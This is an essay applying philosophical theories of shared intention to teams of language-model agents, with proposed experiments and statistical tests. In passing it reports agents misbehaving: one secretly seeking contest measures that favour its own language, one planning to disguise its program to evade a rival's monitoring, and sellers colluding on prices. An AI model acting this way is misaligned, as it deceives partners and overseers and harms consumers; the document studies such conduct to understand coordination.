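Suppose two coding agents rely on each other's intentions, repair clashes between their plans and help each other, but each would carry on unchanged if the other gave up. They meet all of Bratman's conditions except persistence interdependence. This doesn't show that they lack a shared intention or that they nearly have one, because Bratman claims only that agents who meet all the conditions share an intention. Agents who fail a condition might share an intention on some other basis, and meeting most of the conditions doesn't necessarily amount to partly sharing one.

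### Why sufficient conditions are enough for Bratman

Bratman needs only sufficient conditions to support his continuity thesis, which says that once there are individual planners who know enough about one another's minds, acting together on a small scale requires nothing fundamentally new. A single arrangement of ordinary intentions that amounts to acting together would be enough. If there is one, he argues, there is a presumption against theories that add something extra, such as Searle's we-intentions or Gilbert's joint commitments. In his reply to Gilbert, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), he calls the theory "a philosophical experiment".

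Butterfill points out in his lecture notes *Joint Action* that other arrangements could serve the same function without threatening the thesis. Asarnow says in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* that Bratman suggests people can act together without persistence interdependence. So the two coding agents might share an intention even in Bratman's view.

This strategy makes it hard to test whether a team shares an intention. To conclude from Bratman's theory that it does, an investigator needs evidence that the same agents meet every condition with respect to the same J. Most experiments on agent teams bear on only one or two conditions, and they use different models and tasks, so their positive results can't be combined to show that any one team meets them all.

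### Arguing from failure

Failing a condition can still count against a shared intention if the argument is based on what shared intentions do, which is to coordinate action and planning and to frame bargaining.

1. A team shares an intention only if something in its members' attitudes and dispositions does this work.
2. The members fail one of Bratman's conditions, so that condition isn't doing its part of the work.
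3. Nothing else in their attitudes and dispositions does that part.
4. Therefore, the members don't share an intention.

The first premise concerns what we mean by a shared intention, so no experiment could establish it. Bratman identifies shared intention by the three jobs it does, so he has good reason to accept the premise. Asarnow uses the same list only as a guide, and doesn't think that every case of acting together must include all three. Experiments can support the second premise.

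The third premise most needs evidence, because it is a claim that something is absent. Suppose two agents are building a web service and neither is disposed to check the other's plans, but their code fits together because a test program rejects any change that would break the partner's work. The test program isn't part of either agent's attitudes, so the third premise may still be true. Now suppose both agents habitually write their assumptions into a common file and read the file before they start. They never think about fitting in with a partner, but their habits could do everything an intention to mesh would do. The third premise would then be false. To support the premise, an investigator would have to remove outside aids such as the test program and see whether the agents' plans still fit.

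The premise is much safer when a team's plans clash and nobody repairs them, because then nothing has coordinated them. In some CooperBench failures, for example, an agent continued as if it had never read its partner's plan. But a single lapse is weak evidence that an intention was missing, since someone who intends to buy milk and forgets still intended to buy it. The argument works only if agents fail regularly in situations where people who shared an intention would normally succeed.

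### Handcuffed to a steering wheel

Meeting all the conditions would establish shared intention only if the conditions are sufficient. In *Planning for Collective Agency*, Butterfill (2016) tries to imagine two people who meet the conditions without acting together.

Ayesha and Beatrice are in a moving car, each with one hand cuffed to the wheel. Neither is strong enough to steer against the other. Ayesha wants them both to die, and plans to force Beatrice at gunpoint to help drive the car over a cliff. Then a jolt throws the gun out of reach. Ayesha realises that she doesn't need it, because Beatrice plainly also intends that they drive over the cliff. So she now intends that they do it by way of both their intentions. Beatrice's thoughts mirror hers, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

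Butterfill contrasts Ayesha and Beatrice with Thelma and Louise, the friends in the 1991 film who drive off a cliff together to escape the police. Thelma and Louise clearly act together, but Ayesha and Beatrice don't seem to, because each sees the other's intention only as a replacement for a gun. Butterfill leaves persistence interdependence aside, but Ayesha and Beatrice probably meet that condition as well, since neither can now succeed unless the other keeps her intention.

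A defender of Bratman can reply that Ayesha and Beatrice do act together, though for horrible reasons. This fits Bratman's view that participants may have any reason for taking part. Butterfill accepts that his example isn't decisive, and in *Joint Action* he says he is no longer sure it is a counterexample.

Butterfill finds another example more convincing. Two people tilt a table to steer a ball, and each can tilt it along only one axis. One intends that they make the ball hit a red square, and the other that they make it hit a blue cross. Each relies on the other's intention, and their subplans mesh, but they don't share an intention, because they intend different things. A second pair happen to have the same target, but neither makes use of the fact that their targets match. This second pair meet Bratman's conditions, but Butterfill argues that they no more share an intention than the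 first pair do, because only a coincidence separates the two pairs.

Petersson (2015), in *Bratman, Searle, and Simplicity*, discusses a related objection, that Bratman ends up with a weakened notion of collective action because he describes J neutrally to avoid circularity. Bratman had answered this objection at length in his 2014 book. None of these objections has won general agreement. Butterfill (2025), in *Three strategies for shared intention*, writes that after three decades there is still no successful published counterexample to Bratman's theory.

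The examples still matter for agent teams, because a language-model agent could easily treat its partner as Ayesha treats Beatrice. Offering the agent a way around its partner might reveal this, since Ayesha would use the gun if it slid back within reach. But an agent that takes such a shortcut may have met Bratman's conditions until then, just as a person who takes the train only because their car has broken down still intends to take the train. An agent that refuses the shortcut therefore gives better evidence of acting together than the conditions require. For agents whose users separately gave them the same goal, the second example suggests also checking whether any of their behaviour depends on the goal being the same.

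### Commitments that outlast intentions

Gilbert's theory gives more weight to what partners owe each other than to what each privately intends. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* (2009), Gilbert argues that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. If she is right, a team without such a commitment would not share an intention. In her lecture *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), she uses joint commitment to explain why participants have obligations to one another and why someone who wants to leave early needs the others' agreement.

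Gilbert also holds that a shared intention can survive when nobody personally intends to carry it out. Ned and Olive agree to hike to the top of a hill, and on the way each privately decides not to go that far. Gilbert thinks they still share the intention to reach the top until one of them speaks up. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about joint commitment*, quote a version in which a passer-by, Pam, asks how far they intend to go. The hiker answers that their intention was to go to the top, "as indeed it was".

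Bratman considers Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank although both secretly intend to stop on the way. He accepts that the agreement may create obligations. But a shared intention is supposed to explain why people coordinate, and their actual intentions would explain why the walk breaks down. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, is drawn to Gilbert's view but also thinks that what remains is a binding commitment. Blomberg, in a review of *Rational and Social Agency*, agrees that saying "we intend to go for a walk" would be natural in such a case, but doubts that it would be true.

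This objection to Gilbert seems right if the aim is to explain what agents do. If two agents have both secretly abandoned a plan, their agreement is a poor guide to what they will do next. The agreement might still matter a great deal for deciding whether either has wronged the other. Blomberg also notes, in Gilbert's favour, that if we need joint commitments to understand agreements anyway, Bratman's theory gains less from doing without them.

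An investigator applying Gilbert's account to an agent team would look at how the agents treat departures from an agreement. An agent that wants to stop should ask its partner to release it. If it stops without asking, the partner should object, and the first agent should treat the objection as justified. Language models can write convincing complaints and apologies, so the investigator would also need to check whether these change what the agents do. An agent that apologises for leaving and then leaves the same way next time shows little sign of recognising an obligation.

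### Acting together with less

Ludwig accepts Bratman's continuity thesis but thinks Bratman has described a special kind of joint action. If the intentions are already sufficient, they remain sufficient when Bratman adds the beliefs, the interdependence and the common knowledge, but they would also remain sufficient if everyone were required to wear an orange hat. Unlike the hats, Bratman's conditions make the intentions more stable, but so does knowing that you can do what you intend, and that knowledge isn't part of the intention.

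Ludwig similarly objects that requiring participants to intend that their subplans mesh completely sets the standard too high, like defining a good person as someone who goes beyond the call of duty. On his view, the two coding agents could well share an intention even though each would carry on alone. He would look mainly at whether each intends that they build the program through both agents' intentions and subplans that mostly fit together.

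Asarnow goes further and drops planning intentions. Small children and some other animals pursue goals over short periods without the kind of plans Bratman describes. Asarnow starts with hypothetical agents that have only beliefs and desires, and gradually gives them more, including a "taste for sociality", an understanding of what others believe and want, and acceptance of certain norms of rationality. He concludes that if Bratman's planners act together, so do some of these simpler agents. The only difference is that the simpler agents' joint activity doesn't extend over time.

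Asarnow's argument is relevant to models that seem to work out their goals afresh at short intervals. If such a model turned out to have no stable intentions, teams built from it would fail Bratman's conditions from the start, but they might still act together in short exchanges. Asarnow would ask whether each agent understands its partner's goals and wants to pursue something with it, and wouldn't require a long-lasting plan.

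Salomone-Sehr requires still less of participants' minds in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*. Roughly, people act together if their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps to explain why they conform. Coding agents that follow a division of labour from their user could meet this condition without ever considering each other's intentions. Using this condition would make acting together much easier to find in logs, but it wouldn't distinguish between teams that Bratman's conditions help to tell apart.

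### Children, teams and implicit intentions

Bratman's theory requires intentions about other people's intentions, which may seem too complicated for some who act together. The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie raises this problem about young children, and *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention* sets out the evidence. Even fourteen-month-olds spontaneously start joint activities with adults. But in a 2016 experiment by Paulus, three- and five-year-olds who planned ahead when using an apparatus alone didn't plan for another person's actions. Seven-year-olds showed some joint planning and improved with practice, while adults planned jointly from the first trials.

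Bratman replies that the complicated contents can be implicit in a person's dispositions. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody consciously thinks about interlocking intentions and meshing subplans, but it doesn't address Paulus's results, because the younger children apparently lacked the disposition as well as the thought. If they still acted together, they did so in a way that Bratman's conditions don't describe. That wouldn't refute him, since he offers only sufficient conditions, but it would make failing the conditions weaker evidence that agents lack a shared intention. AI agents that program well alone but neglect a partner's plans resemble these children.

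Allowing implicit contents doesn't make the test too easy for simple machines. On the functional reading, an intention has to guide planning in many situations. An agent that intends to fit in with its partner should be able to ask about an unclear plan, redesign its own part or give up a tempting option, as the problem requires. One could say that a backup program has an implicit intention to mesh if it pauses whenever another program needs the network. But pausing is its only response, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

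Language-model agents do have such a range of responses, but their behaviour can depend heavily on wording. An agent might protect its partner's plan when the prompt calls the partner a teammate, and overwrite the same plan when the prompt calls it another process. A traveller who is ready to help his companion stays ready when someone calls her a passenger. Before crediting an agent with an implicit intention, an investigator should therefore test whether its behaviour stays the same when the description changes but the situation does not. The reply also makes what agents write about their intentions weaker evidence, since either the dispositions or the written statement can occur without the other.

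Pacherie's own account doesn't require intentions about intentions. As *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* quotes it, two people share an intention to do A if each sees himself as a member of their team and believes that the other does too, each reasons that A is the team's best choice, and each therefore intends to do his part.

Team reasoning differs from predicting what a partner will do. Suppose two agents that can't communicate must each choose a file format. The program runs fast if both choose X, runs slowly if both choose Y, and fails if they choose differently. An agent reasoning individually should match the choice it expects from its partner, so it has to guess what that will be. An agent that asks what the two of them should do can easily see that both should choose X, so it chooses X.

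Pacherie, following the economist Michael Bacharach, treats identification with a group as involuntary and thinks that cues in the situation can trigger it. The line "you are part of a team" in a prompt might be such a cue for a language model, or might only make the model write "we" more often. To tell which, an investigator would need to see the agent choose what is best for the team because it is best for the team. One objection is that these conditions are too weak. They require each person to believe that the other identifies with the team, but not that the other has worked out what is best for the team or intends to do his part. Two people could therefore meet the conditions while each doubts that the other will do anything, and they would hardly seem to share an intention.

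In *Modest Sociality* (2014), Pacherie also questions whether the mental capacities that support individual planning are enough for acting together. If she is right, a model that does excellent work on its own might still be unable to share an intention with a partner.

### Theories that agents could follow

These disagreements may arise partly because the accounts describe different things. Butterfill distinguishes three strategies for explaining shared intention. On the plural strategy, two people have one intention between them, as siblings have one mother. On the aggregate strategy, the group is a separate subject with intentions of its own. Bratman's reductive strategy explains shared intention using only the individuals' attitudes. Butterfill thinks each strategy may be the only way to describe some cases correctly.

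Butterfill's main argument is that people can put a theory of shared intention into practice. Two housemates who have just read Bratman, for example, might face a pile of dirty dishes and deliberately form the intentions he lists, writing them down to keep track. Two others, who have read a different philosopher, might consider themselves joint owners of one intention to wash up, and act accordingly. If these ideas influence what each pair does, Butterfill argues, we have some reason to accept each pair's theory as true of that pair.

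Developers could try to create a shared intention among agents by putting Bratman's conditions in a prompt. The team might then have the kind of shared intention he describes, but it would provide little evidence about what agents do without such a prompt. Developers could also tell agents to work out what a single body called "the project" would prefer and then carry out its preferences. This aggregate strategy differs from adding up individual aims because the project could prefer something that none of the agents prefers. Butterfill admits that his conclusion seems to allow almost any theory, and he wants theorists to specify what they are trying to explain before they explain it.

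### One contest, several verdicts

Three agents had conflicting orders for a backend migration and settled the conflict with a contest, which is a good case for comparing these accounts. J is again the whole contest, including acceptance of the result. The losers conceded as agreed, but the Rust agent had privately looked for measures that would favour its own language.

| Account | What matters most | Did the agents share an intention, or act together? |
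|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Whether all of his conditions hold | Not established, because the Rust agent probably didn't intend that their subplans mesh |
| Ludwig | Whether they intended the contest by way of each other's intentions, with a rough fit between subplans | Probably |
| Gilbert | Whether they openly committed themselves to the contest as a body | Yes, if agents can make joint commitments |
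| Pacherie | Whether each reasoned about what was best for the team | Probably not |
| Asarnow | Whether they had social capacities that can do the work of shared intention | Perhaps, but a contest that takes this long may need planning |
| Salomone-Sehr | Whether an agreed plan explains their conduct | Yes, they acted together |

Ludwig, Gilbert and Pacherie disagree mostly about the Rust agent's scheming. Ludwig can accept it, because he thinks that siblings act together even when one occasionally undermines the other, as long as they still achieve their joint goal. For Gilbert, the scheming would be a breach of a commitment, which presupposes that the agents had made one, and the other agents would have been entitled to complain if they had known. For Pacherie, it is evidence that the Rust agent was asking what was best for Rust rather than for the three of them.

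Butterfill's work suggests two further ways to judge the contest. *Planning for Collective Agency* proposes that people act together if each intends that they do J, each makes a single plan for everyone's actions, and the plans match predictably and not by accident. Copies of one model might be unusually good at producing matching plans. But the Rust agent treated the others' trust as something to exploit, so it probably wasn't planning for all three in this sense. On his later paper's account, it would matter whether the agents had adopted some idea of themselves as a group and were trying to live up to it. The agreement and the concessions fit that, but they could equally come from three agents that each accepted a fair procedure.

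Gilbert's and Bratman's accounts differ more sharply if the story changes slightly. Suppose that, before the results come in, all three agents privately decide to ignore them and restart their own migrations, but none has said so or acted on the decision. Gilbert would hold that they still share the intention to abide by the result, and that each owes it to the others to do so. Bratman would hold that they no longer share that intention, because none of them still intends that they abide by the result. Their messages up to that point could be identical to those of three agents that meant to keep their word.

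## Rival explanations and the observations that would separate them

Agents can send cooperative messages and coordinate smoothly even if none of them intends that the team do anything together. They may be doing separate jobs side by side, or following a schedule from outside the team. They may be copies of one model that make the same choices, or each may be adjusting to the others for its own benefit. A real team's coordination can come from all of these sources at once, and a team that shares an intention may also use a schedule, so an investigator should remove these sources and see how much coordination remains.

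### Separate jobs and outside schedules

Anthropic set 45 agents running Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. Together they found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens. For comparison, Anthropic gave independent agents particular sections of the code to search, and these found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

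The swarm found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But the independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, and about half of the swarm's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core directories, the two methods found similar numbers per token, so the swarm's apparent advantage came largely from where its agents were free to look. The swarm's agents also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have involved some coordination. But each flaw an agent finds counts whatever the others do, so a high total can come from parallel work in which no agent's plan depends on another's.

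Writing a program together demands more because the parts have to fit, but someone outside the team can arrange that too. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) tested a planner that divides up coding tasks before the agents start. Each task comes with a list of the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. The planner never lets two agents change the same file at once, and it orders the merges so that a new interface is in place before the code that uses it. If the lists are accurate, no interfaces depend on each other in a circle, and the agents follow the plan, their edits can't collide.

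Muku used a benchmark called NP-Bench to compare the planner with two alternatives, no coordination and warnings about teammates' edits. Across nine scenarios with simulated agents, the work combined cleanly in one without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with the planner. Merge conflicts fell from 13 without coordination to 12 with warnings and 0 with the planner.

In a test with live agents, one agent changed an invoice's amount field from dollars to cents and renamed it, while another wrote code to add up invoices. The two files merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless the second agent used the new field. With Claude Opus 4.8, all 15 runs failed without coordination, all 15 failed with a vague warning, and all 15 succeeded with the planner. But the planner also told the second agent exactly what the new field would look like, so, as Muku points out, the result doesn't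 show whether the scheduling or the information made the difference.

Muku attributes the planner's benefit to how it allocates work rather than to the models' reasoning. If so, the agents' subplans fit together because each agent followed its assignment, and neither needed any attitude towards the other's success. In a separate test of whether agents would follow assignments, all five left alone a file that the planner had reserved for a teammate.

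*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a stricter system, in which agents must declare their edits before making them. A control program then lets each agent go ahead, makes it wait or rejects its declaration. Nikolaev calls these declarations "change intents", but they are more like reservations, since an agent can file one without caring whether its partner succeeds. In a trial on six CooperBench pairs, two passed with no control. The version that reserved every planned edit in advance got all six to pass, but only by making every pair take turns. A more flexible version let three pairs work in parallel, and three of the six passed.

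Nikolaev ran each pair once per method and offers the trial only as a check that the mechanism works. Pairs that always took turns passed four times out of six, so the perfect score may be partly luck. Taking turns also makes the problem easier, because an agent that starts after its partner has finished only has to fit its plan to existing code.

### Copies that make the same choice

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". An observer who saw only the name might have assumed that they had agreed on a convention, but all 18 ran the same model and started at the same time. In another experiment, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and each create something impressive, over half of the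 agents built either ray tracers, which render realistic images, or compilers that can compile themselves.

Two copies of an agent that must independently pick the same file format will probably succeed because they are alike, but for the same reason, copies that must pick different branch names will collide. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

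A team that coordinates only through sameness should therefore match choices well but divide things up badly. A shared intention should help with both, at least if the agents can communicate. Sameness may also matter less outside the laboratory, where Anthropic expects agents to behave less alike because they will have different histories and often run different models.

### Adjusting for one's own sake

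Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a simulated market where all paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

The agents with the private channel may have shared an intention, since conspirators can intend to keep prices up together. The silent sellers are a better example of strategic adjustment. Each can match the others' prices because it expects them to respond if it undercuts them, without intending that the others do well. If they were all copies of one model, sameness might also explain part of the matching.

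Philosophers have found strategic adjustment hard to exclude. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that it seems to satisfy Bratman's basic conditions for shared intention. Their example is Hawk-Dove, a game in which two people want the same resource. Each can play dove, offering to share but backing down if challenged, or hawk, demanding everything and being ready to fight.

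| | Second player: dove | Second player: hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: dove** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First player: hawk** | 3, 0 | −5, −5 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff. Suppose everyone knows that first players almost always play hawk and second players almost always play dove. Then neither player can do better by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose also that each intends this outcome, knows that the other does too, and expects it to come about partly because of the other's intention. Gold and Sugden argue that the players seem to meet Bratman's basic conditions, even though one is taking everything.

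Bratman could reply that the second player doesn't intend this outcome, but only expects the first to play hawk and chooses its best response. He also requires mutual responsiveness and, for shared cooperative activity, readiness to help. Gold and Sugden object that he states these further conditions only informally, so they rely on an intuitive idea of cooperation. An experiment can make the conditions more definite by testing what the second player would do to bring about the joint outcome if that outcome brought the player no personal benefit.

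It's quite possible that language-model agents plan their own activities and are skilled at strategic interaction, but lack the capacity for shared intention. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman accepts that some creatures may be like this.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses "intention" in a sense that would fit such agents. It defines a behavioural intention as a rule that takes the history of a repeated game and returns the next move, then infers from agents' moves which standard strategy fits best. A seller that always matched the lowest price would have an intention in this sense. Bratman requires more of an intention, but fitting such rules to agents' moves is a good way to get exact predictions from the strategic explanation.

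### Riedl's test for complementary roles

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are.

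Suppose the target is 133. If all ten agents guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all move to 14, it is 140. Agents that search in exactly the same way will never hit the target, because their total is always a multiple of ten. They can succeed only by behaving differently, for instance if seven stay at 13 while three move to 14.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the characters and added an instruction to think about what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group".

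The main test of whether the group's past predicts its future better than its members do singly has four steps.

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from every guess. If the target is 133, a guess of 15 becomes 1.7. The ten results add up to the group's error for that round.
2. Calculate how much the group's error in one round reveals about its error in the next. This is their mutual information, the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.
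3. Calculate how much each agent's guess reveals by itself about the group's next error, and subtract all ten amounts.
4. Repeat the calculation on shuffled data to see what chance would produce.

In symbols, if V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's adjusted guess and I is mutual information, the score is

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

Riedl shuffled the data in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents within a round keeps the round's total but removes any lasting roles. Rearranging blocks of rounds breaks the connections across time. Riedl also compared the groups with simple programs that all searched by halving the range. The programs usually failed unless the target was divisible by the size of the group.

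The score S has a weakness. If several agents carry the same information, step 3 subtracts it several times, which can hide a real group effect. Riedl therefore also used information decomposition, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain more fully. It divides what two agents reveal about some outcome into four parts:

total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy.

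Redundancy is information that either agent provides alone, while synergy is information that only the two provide together. Suppose each of two agents guesses high or low at random, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. One guess gives no information about whether the next total will be too high, but both guesses together determine it, so all the information is synergy. Agents that always guess alike can provide only redundancy. Riedl measured synergy for each of the 45 pairs in a group, using the pair's next two guesses as the outcome, and took the median.

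### What the prompt changed

Riedl found synergy on average with all three prompts, but the evidence is uneven. On the whole-group score, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a 5% significance test, fewer than expected by chance. The positive result comes from pooling hundreds of groups. On the pair measure, about 32% of groups passed, but the share was lowest for the prompt about thinking of others (18%, compared with 37% for the plain prompt and 44% for personas). In a stricter version that also accounted for the simple search programs, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy.

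The choice of prompt had a clearer effect on how well any three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. These guesses predicted almost nothing with the plain and persona prompts, and significantly more when agents were told to think about the others. Agents given this last prompt also settled into more distinct roles, with some regularly guessing higher than others. But three agents' guesses usually predicted no more than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl concludes that the groups' stability came from alignment between pairs.

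Adding an instruction to think about the other agents didn't significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups succeeded 75% of the time with personas alone and 71% with the added instruction. For Qwen3 groups, success fell from 71% to 58%, and the agents often reasoned in circles as they tried to combine a sensible search with guesses about what the others were doing.

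Redundancy and synergy together predicted success (p = 0.014), though neither did alone, probably because the game requires both. All the agents have to follow the same clue and guess lower when the total is too high, or the group won't close in on the target. Following the same clue makes their guesses partly redundant. But if they all move by the same amount, they keep overshooting, so they also have to compensate for one another by moving differently, which appears as synergy.

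Riedl measured both quantities in the first ten rounds because failing groups play longer and have more time to develop patterns. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that synergy caused the success.

The test uses only the agents' guesses, so it can detect complementary roles but not why the agents took them. The roles would look the same if a scheduler had told seven agents to stay put and three to move. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in simple learning systems. A team with a shared intention could also show no synergy if its task only required everyone to do the same thing.

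The agents in this game had a joint aim, since every prompt told them to help their group reach the number. But they could not see one another's plans, so they could not respond to them in Bratman's sense. A high synergy score is good evidence against pure sameness, but scheduling, strategic adjustment and shared intention remain possible explanations.

### Six interventions

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that different goals can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, an agent that values every outcome equally could rationally do anything. They propose treating a group as a single agent if this correctly predicts how the group will behave when someone intervenes. This standard is looser than Bratman's, since it ignores what members think of one another and might count a school of fish as an agent. But interventions can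 also be used to test Bratman's conditions.

The table gives the predictions for two agents, A and B, that are building a web service together. J stands for their building a working service. "Own score" means whatever A gains apart from J.

| Intervention | Parallel work | Outside schedule | Sameness | Strategic adjustment | Shared intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change B's plan, in a way that does or doesn't matter to J | A ignores both changes | A responds only to new assignments | A ignores changes that only B knows about | A responds if its own score is at stake | A responds if J is at stake |
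| Replace B with a different model | Little effect | Little effect | Coordination breaks down | A learns to predict B | A and B work out how to fit together |
| Remove the scheduler but keep messages | Little effect | Clashes increase and continue | Little effect | They divide the work if it pays each of them | They divide the work and repair clashes |
| Offer A a shortcut that bypasses B | A takes it if it helps with A's task | A takes it unless its assignment forbids it | Copies decide alike | A takes it if it pays | A normally works through B |
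| Make adjusting costly to A's own score but necessary for J | A doesn't adjust | A adjusts if told to | Copies decide alike | A refuses | A usually adjusts |
| Withdraw B | A carries on | A carries on or waits for instructions | A carries on | A does whatever pays best | A tries to bring B back, then reconsiders J |

An experimenter could change B's plan in a way that matters by having B announce that its page now needs cached data to last 120 seconds instead of 60, and in a way that doesn't by having B rename a variable that only B uses. A log like the one in *COOP²* could record whether A changes its plan in each case. If A doesn't respond, it may not have reconsidered its plan at all, a problem that Goel and colleagues reduced by interrupting their agents. The experimenter could ask A to review its plan after both kinds of change and see whether it then treats them differently.

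A replacement model should be about as good at the work as the original, or worse results might only reflect weaker programming. Experimenters could instead keep the same model and give the two agents different histories. This intervention mainly helps detect sameness, since strategists and agents that share an intention would both have to get used to a new partner.

When experimenters remove a scheduler, they should leave the agents some other way to coordinate. Muku's agents without coordination worked blind to one another, so we can't tell from their failures what they might have arranged for themselves. CooperBench is closer to the right comparison because its agents had no scheduler but could talk, though their separate assignments complicate it.

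The shortcut is a practical version of the trunk case. Agent A must be allowed to take it, because otherwise its refusal might only show that it follows rules.

Researchers have already tested children by withdrawing a partner. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* describes an experiment in which a puppet unexpectedly stopped while it and a child were walking to fetch some containers. Of the children who had agreed to play together with the puppet, 67% waited for it or helped it, compared with 20% of those who had been playing individually. The comparison included only 33 children, but the difference was statistically significant.

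Researchers have looked for similar behaviour in apes. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* lists attempts to restart an interrupted activity among the possible signs of joint commitment. But it also notes a debate over whether behavioural markers can represent mental states.

For AI agents, an experimenter could pause B halfway through and give A the ability to restart it. A strategist would also restart B if it needed B's help, so the task should let A finish alone for the same score. Even then, A might restart B out of habit or because restarting stopped programs is good practice. The experimenter should also pause a program that has nothing to do with J and see whether A restarts that too.

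### An invented example with 200 runs

A strategist and an agent that shares an intention can behave the same way under several of these interventions. The clearest way to separate them is to set up a case where J requires an adjustment that lowers the agent's own score. Jørgensen and colleagues give a useful principle for designing such a test: an agent that only makes the best response to its partner ignores changes in the partner's payoff, as long as the partner's behaviour stays the same. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its own score should ignore a change in what J needs if nothing else changes.

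The numbers in this example are invented. Agents A and B have nearly finished the web service when B tells A that the service will fail unless A reworks its cache. In 100 runs, the rework would raise A's score by five points, and in another 100 it would lower A's score by five. B sends the same message in every run. Each run ends after A decides, so A can't expect B to return the favour.

The investigator first needs to know how often each kind of agent would do the rework. To estimate the rate for strategic adjustment, the investigator could test agents instructed to maximise only their own scores. A standard for shared intention is harder to find, but agents with Bratman's conditions in their prompt might provide a rough one. Suppose these trials give the predicted rates in the table.

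| Effect on A's score | Shared intention predicts | Strategic adjustment predicts | A does the rework | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 points | 90% | 85% | 88 of 100 runs | 1.2 |
| Loses 5 points | 70% | 20% | 62 of 100 runs | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the results are if the agents share an intention than if they are only adjusting strategically. If the two predicted rates are p and q, and A does the rework in k of n runs, the ratio is

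(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

When the rework benefits A, the likelihood ratio is (0.90/0.85)⁸⁸ × (0.10/0.15)¹², or about 1.2. A did what J required in 88% of runs, but this is almost no evidence of a shared intention, because a strategist would have done much the same. When the rework burdens A, each run in which A does it multiplies the ratio by 3.5, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.375. The ratio is then 3.5⁶² × 0.375³⁸, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷, even though A did the rework in only 62% of runs.

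That enormous figure is reliable only if the runs are independent, as the formula assumes. Copies of one model in nearly identical situations tend to decide alike, so 100 runs may contain much less information than 100 independent ones. If they contain only as much information as ten independent runs, the ratio drops to the tenth root of the original figure, or about 57. An investigator who first thought strategic adjustment ten times as likely as shared intention would then think shared intention about six times as likely as strategic adjustment.

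The conclusion also depends heavily on the trial runs. Suppose agents instructed to care only about their own scores still did the rework 60% of the time, perhaps because losing five points mattered little to them. The ratio would then be about 0.25, even before allowing for similar runs, and the same 62 reworks would slightly favour strategic adjustment. An investigator should check that agents respond to the score. The score must also be separate from J, because if the user rewards both agents only for a working service, a strategist has good reason to do whatever the service needs.

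Explanations beyond the two compared could also account for A accepting the loss. An agent with a general habit of helping might accept it, so the experiment needs a comparison that tests whether A helps selectively. An agent that wants the service but regards B as a tool would also accept it. Accepting the loss from the rework shows that A gives J priority over its own score, but the shortcut and B's withdrawal are better tests of whether A intends J by way of B.

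### Messages, reasoning traces and internal measurements

By the same arithmetic, messages alone are weak evidence of shared intention. Suppose 95% of agents that share an intention write something like "happy to coordinate", and so do 93% of strategists. One such message then has a likelihood ratio of 1.02. In Anthropic's pricing game, an agent wrote that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches" while maximising its own profit. A strategist often gains from sounding cooperative, and language models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people talk like teammates. An unfriendly message might be more informative, because fewer agents of either kind have a reason to send one.

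Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and partners usually can't see it. These traces can reveal motives that are unlikely to show up in messages. Before the contest over the backend, for example, the Rust agent privately noted that Rust would probably win and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". In another run, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

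A reasoning trace is most convincing when it contains something the agent would have reason to hide, and reassuring traces are weaker evidence. In Riedl's experiment, the prompt told an agent to think about the others, and the agent then wrote that it hoped its "compañeros" would guess the numbers on either side of its own. The apparent teamwork may only reflect the prompt. The written reasoning may also differ from what produces the action. An investigator can check this by changing the circumstances the trace cites. If A writes that it is reworking the cache because the service needs it, A should normally stop once the service no longer needs it.

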